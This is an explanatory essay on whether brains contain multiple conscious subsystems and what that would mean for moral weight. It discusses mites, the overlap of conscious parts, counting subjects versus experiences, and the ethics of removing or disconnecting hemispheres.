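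Theories that allow for conscious subsystems also tend to allow for conscious mites and ants. Between 1.5 and 2.5 million mites live on an average person's body, and together they have perhaps 1 per cent as many neurons as the person's brain. Fischer and colleagues think the expected number of conscious systems among the mites might still be within a factor of ten of the number in the brain. One reason is that a mite has to meet fewer conditions to count as conscious, since its nervous system runs a whole animal and is not part of a larger mind. An estimated 20 quadrillion ants are also alive at any time, or about 2.5 million for every person. So someone moved by large expected numbers may have more reason to study the welfare of invertebrates than to spend more on humans.

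Fischer and colleagues give the claims behind conscious subsystems very low probabilities, mainly because they doubt that small circuits have the right organisation to be conscious. They add that any such probabilities are fragile, because nobody can yet test the claims and a clever new argument could change the numbers considerably. Someone could also propose that small brains have the most intense feelings because they lack the means to dampen them, which would favour insects over people. A charity that followed each new estimate would waste money and lose the staff and momentum that lasting projects need. Fischer and colleagues recommend treating different types of brain neutrally until there is better evidence, or at least limiting how much money depends on the hypothesis.

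A fragile probability estimate isn't necessarily a low one, so fragility alone cannot justify ignoring conscious subsystems altogether. It better supports doing more research before making decisions that are hard to reverse. Treating all types of brain neutrally is also a substantive moral position, since it gives a mite's brain the same moral standing as a human's unless some other factor distinguishes them.

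A more general objection is to maximising expected value. If an outcome's value has no upper limit, a tiny probability of an enormous number of subjects can determine every decision. Some alternative methods limit how much such outcomes count, and Fischer and colleagues expect these methods to give conscious subsystems similar or substantially less weight than maximising expected value does.

They allow that the hypothesis could matter more to people who already prioritize the distant future. Digital minds might contain conscious parts too, perhaps more per individual than humans do, so the future could contain even more subjects than those people expect. But this would hardly persuade someone who doubts that we can predict or influence the distant future at all.

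### When the parts overlap

In a comment on the report, Luke Roelofs said that the assumption that conscious parts don't overlap seems unmotivated. If something can be conscious while being a closely integrated part of something larger, it is hard to see why two conscious parts could not share neurons. Roelofs thinks that without the assumption, the number of subjects probably becomes indeterminate. Even the hemispheres overlap in the relevant sense, because both rely on the same midbrain and other deep structures.

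Michael St. Jules, one of the report's authors, replied that they had assumed no overlap to keep the presentation simple. He expects some overlap but thinks that deciding how to count it is partly a moral question. Suppose a left hemisphere, a right hemisphere and the two together are all conscious. One rule would let us count any two of these subjects, but not all three. Another would let each neuron help identify only one subject, even if it contributed to several. He thinks that under rules like these, the number of subjects grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of neurons.

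Without such a rule, the totals could grow exponentially with brain size, because adding one neuron doubles the number of possible groups of neurons. If most large groups were conscious and each counted separately, a person with a slightly bigger brain would matter astronomically more than another person, and whales and elephants would matter more than either. St. Jules finds this very counterintuitive, though he admits that his intuition may depend on having assumed that there were no such differences in the number of subjects. His rules avoid this result by limiting what we count, so the total no longer measures only what is in the brain.

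Tomasik thinks that the difficulty affects all utilitarian sums, because minds have fuzzy edges and can contain one another. He considers several ways to choose what to add up:

- We could count only the smallest minds or only the largest. In Block's example of a billion people who imitate a brain by radio, this would ignore either the collective mind or the people who operate the radios.
- We could count every possible system. If the observable universe contained 10⁸⁰ atoms, there would be about 2 to the power of 10⁸⁰ systems, including one made from half of your brain and half of a stranger's.
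- We could describe the kind of processing that makes up a feeling such as fear, then count the smallest systems that carry it out. This would exclude a person plus some of the air in front of them, because the air adds nothing.

Tomasik finds the last option somewhat promising, but there may be a vast number of kinds of feeling to describe. His rough method for now is to choose the most obvious levels of organisation, count the most obvious individuals at each level, and weight them by how sentient they seem. This works well enough for comparing people with chickens, but it helps little with a brain, where people dispute whether hemispheres or smaller circuits are individuals at all. The same problem arises for anyone who wants to maximise something else with vague boundaries, such as love or knowledge.

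A modest number of extra subjects would make much less difference. Gottlieb's probabilities imply at most 1.1 expected subjects per split-brain patient, assuming each patient has either one or two, and at most 1.2 per octopus, assuming each octopus has either one or nine. St. Jules likewise thinks that one or two extra subjects per brain would have little effect on how we should divide resources between species.

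### One pain and two subjects

In a 2024 article, Roelofs and Jeff Sebo ask what we should add up if two subjects can have the very same experience. If we count subjects, a shared pain is twice as bad as an unshared one, but if we count experiences, the two pains are equally bad. They imagine that you and a friend share only the sensations from your left hand, and that someone hits the hand with a hammer. The table gives invented amounts of badness for this case and some variations.

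| Case | Total badness, counting subjects | Total badness, counting experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate people each have a pain of 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Two subjects share one pain of 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Two subjects share a sensation with a badness of 2, and each has 8 more of distress that the other doesn't feel | 20 | 18 |
| A million almost identical subjects in one body share one pain of 10 | 10 million | 10 |

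Counting experiences seems unfair in the second case. Suppose a doctor can treat either the connected pair or two unconnected people who each have a pain of 6. If we count experiences, the doctor should treat the unconnected people, because their pain adds up to 12, even though each member of the pair is suffering more than either of them.

Counting subjects gives the wrong answer if every person consists of many overlapping subjects. A larger person would contain more of them, so hitting that person's hand would be much worse than hitting a smaller person's, even if the two pains felt the same.

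Roelofs and Sebo resolve the conflict by counting experiences while locating most of a pain's badness outside the shared sensation. They think how good or bad a sensation is depends largely on the rest of a person's mental life. You and your friend would each have your own fear, frustrated plans and bad memories, as in the third case. The pair's total is then 18, so the doctor should treat them first. The subjects in the cloud share almost everything, so they have little unshared distress to add.

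If Krista and Tatiana Hogan share the taste of ketchup, that taste seems to contribute to a pleasant experience for Krista and an unpleasant one for Tatiana. People also enjoy horror films and painful exercise, so the same kind of sensation can make one experience worse and another better. But these examples don't show that all unpleasantness works this way. Roelofs and Sebo accept that their solution would fail if neuroscientists found that a self-contained module in the brain produces unpleasantness, and they defend it only to the extent that unpleasantness depends on the whole mind.

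Javier-Castellanos (2023), in *Should the Number of Overlapping Experiencers Count?*, discusses a harder case. Manuel and Jimena have equally painful migraines, and there is one spare painkiller. Manuel will later split into two people. According to one account of personal identity, both already share his body, so giving him the pill would help more people. That seems a poor reason to prefer him. Someone could reply that the two people share one pain, so the pill relieves no more pain in Manuel than in Jimena, but Javier-Castellanos argues that this reply fails. As Roelofs and Sebo describe the objection, it is a mistake to focus on the pains themselves, since pains are bad only because they are bad for the beings who feel them.

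Roelofs and Sebo answer that a pain is bad largely because of what it does to someone's experience as a whole. This is convincing for the two friends, whose minds are mostly separate. It is less convincing for Manuel, because the two people in his body share their whole experience until they split, so there is still only one bad experience to count. Anyone who thinks that each sufferer must count separately will not be persuaded. Roelofs and Sebo also leave open whether it would help to merge two patients' minds during an agonising procedure, so that there was one stream of pain instead of two.

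If we count experiences rather than subjects, the moral weight that parts of a brain add depends on whether their experiences are also the person's. If a hemisphere shares the person's headache and all of the distress it causes, the hemisphere adds nothing to the count. But if 400 subsystems each have a separate pain that the person cannot detect, there are 400 pains to count by either method. Counting experiences therefore prevents crowds of almost identical subjects from adding weight, but it doesn't reduce the totals that Fischer and colleagues calculated.

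Roelofs and Sebo's view casts doubt on the assumption that a part feels bad whenever the person does. If feelings depend on the structure of a whole mind, a large part such as a hemisphere will often feel much as the person does, but a person could be happy while none of a million tiny parts were. The assumption is therefore most doubtful for parts of 10,000 neurons, which produce the largest totals.

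### Removing or disconnecting a hemisphere

Blackmon argues that each healthy hemisphere is conscious, so a conscious being may die when surgeons remove one. If they instead disconnect the hemisphere and leave it in the skull, the being may live on, unable to sense the world or act in it, which he compares to permanent solitary confinement. Some operations remove part of the hemisphere and disconnect the rest. Blackmon admits that a disconnected hemisphere might drift into unconsciousness, but warns against believing this just because it is comforting. Researchers have since recorded strong slow waves in disconnected hemispheres, which are a better reason to believe it, though not a conclusive one.

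Surgeons detach hemispheres that are already badly damaged, so there may be little consciousness in them to lose. In reply, Blackmon imagines an accident that destroys a patient's healthy hemisphere and leaves only the impaired one. If the patient survived and was conscious, we would not dismiss their interests because their brain was damaged. This shows that damage alone doesn't justify dismissing a hemisphere's interests, but it doesn't show that the hemispheres surgeons actually detach could support a conscious person.

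Someone who rejects Blackmon's view of intact brains may still have reason to worry about disconnection. According to integrated information theory, a hemisphere that belongs to a more integrated pair is not conscious, so removing it would not kill a second subject. But leaving it alive and disconnected could create one, if enough integrated activity continued inside it. Both sides of the dispute about intact brains therefore have a reason to find out whether disconnected hemispheres are conscious.

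Consent is also less straightforward if the patient's brain contains another subject. *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?* (2022) argues that typical adults may contain *non-agential subjects*, which have morally significant experiences but are not responsible for some or all of the person's voluntary actions. If a hemisphere is such a subject, it might have no part in the patient's choice to have surgery. Blackmon raises the possibility that the hemisphere does take part in the decision, so that its loss could be a "partial self-sacrifice". When the patient is a young child, the parents decide instead, and they could be choosing for a second subject they haven't considered.

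Blackmon says that these operations can greatly improve the lives of the patients who survive them, and he asks for a better account of when they are permissible, not for surgeons to stop. Giving a hemisphere full moral weight would not automatically forbid surgery, because severe seizures may harm both hemispheres, and an operation might save one subject when doing nothing would leave two in a terrible condition. But doctors would still have to treat the loss of the hemisphere as a possible death, as well as a loss of abilities for the patient.

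The possibility that a disconnected hemisphere is conscious would give doctors a reason to monitor it for signs of consciousness, and to consider how to end or relieve any suffering they found. Choosing between removing a hemisphere and disconnecting it is harder, because nobody knows whether an isolated hemisphere would have experiences, or whether they would be pleasant, unpleasant or neither. If one operation is clearly safer for the patient, that is a much stronger reason to choose it than any current guess about what the hemisphere would feel.
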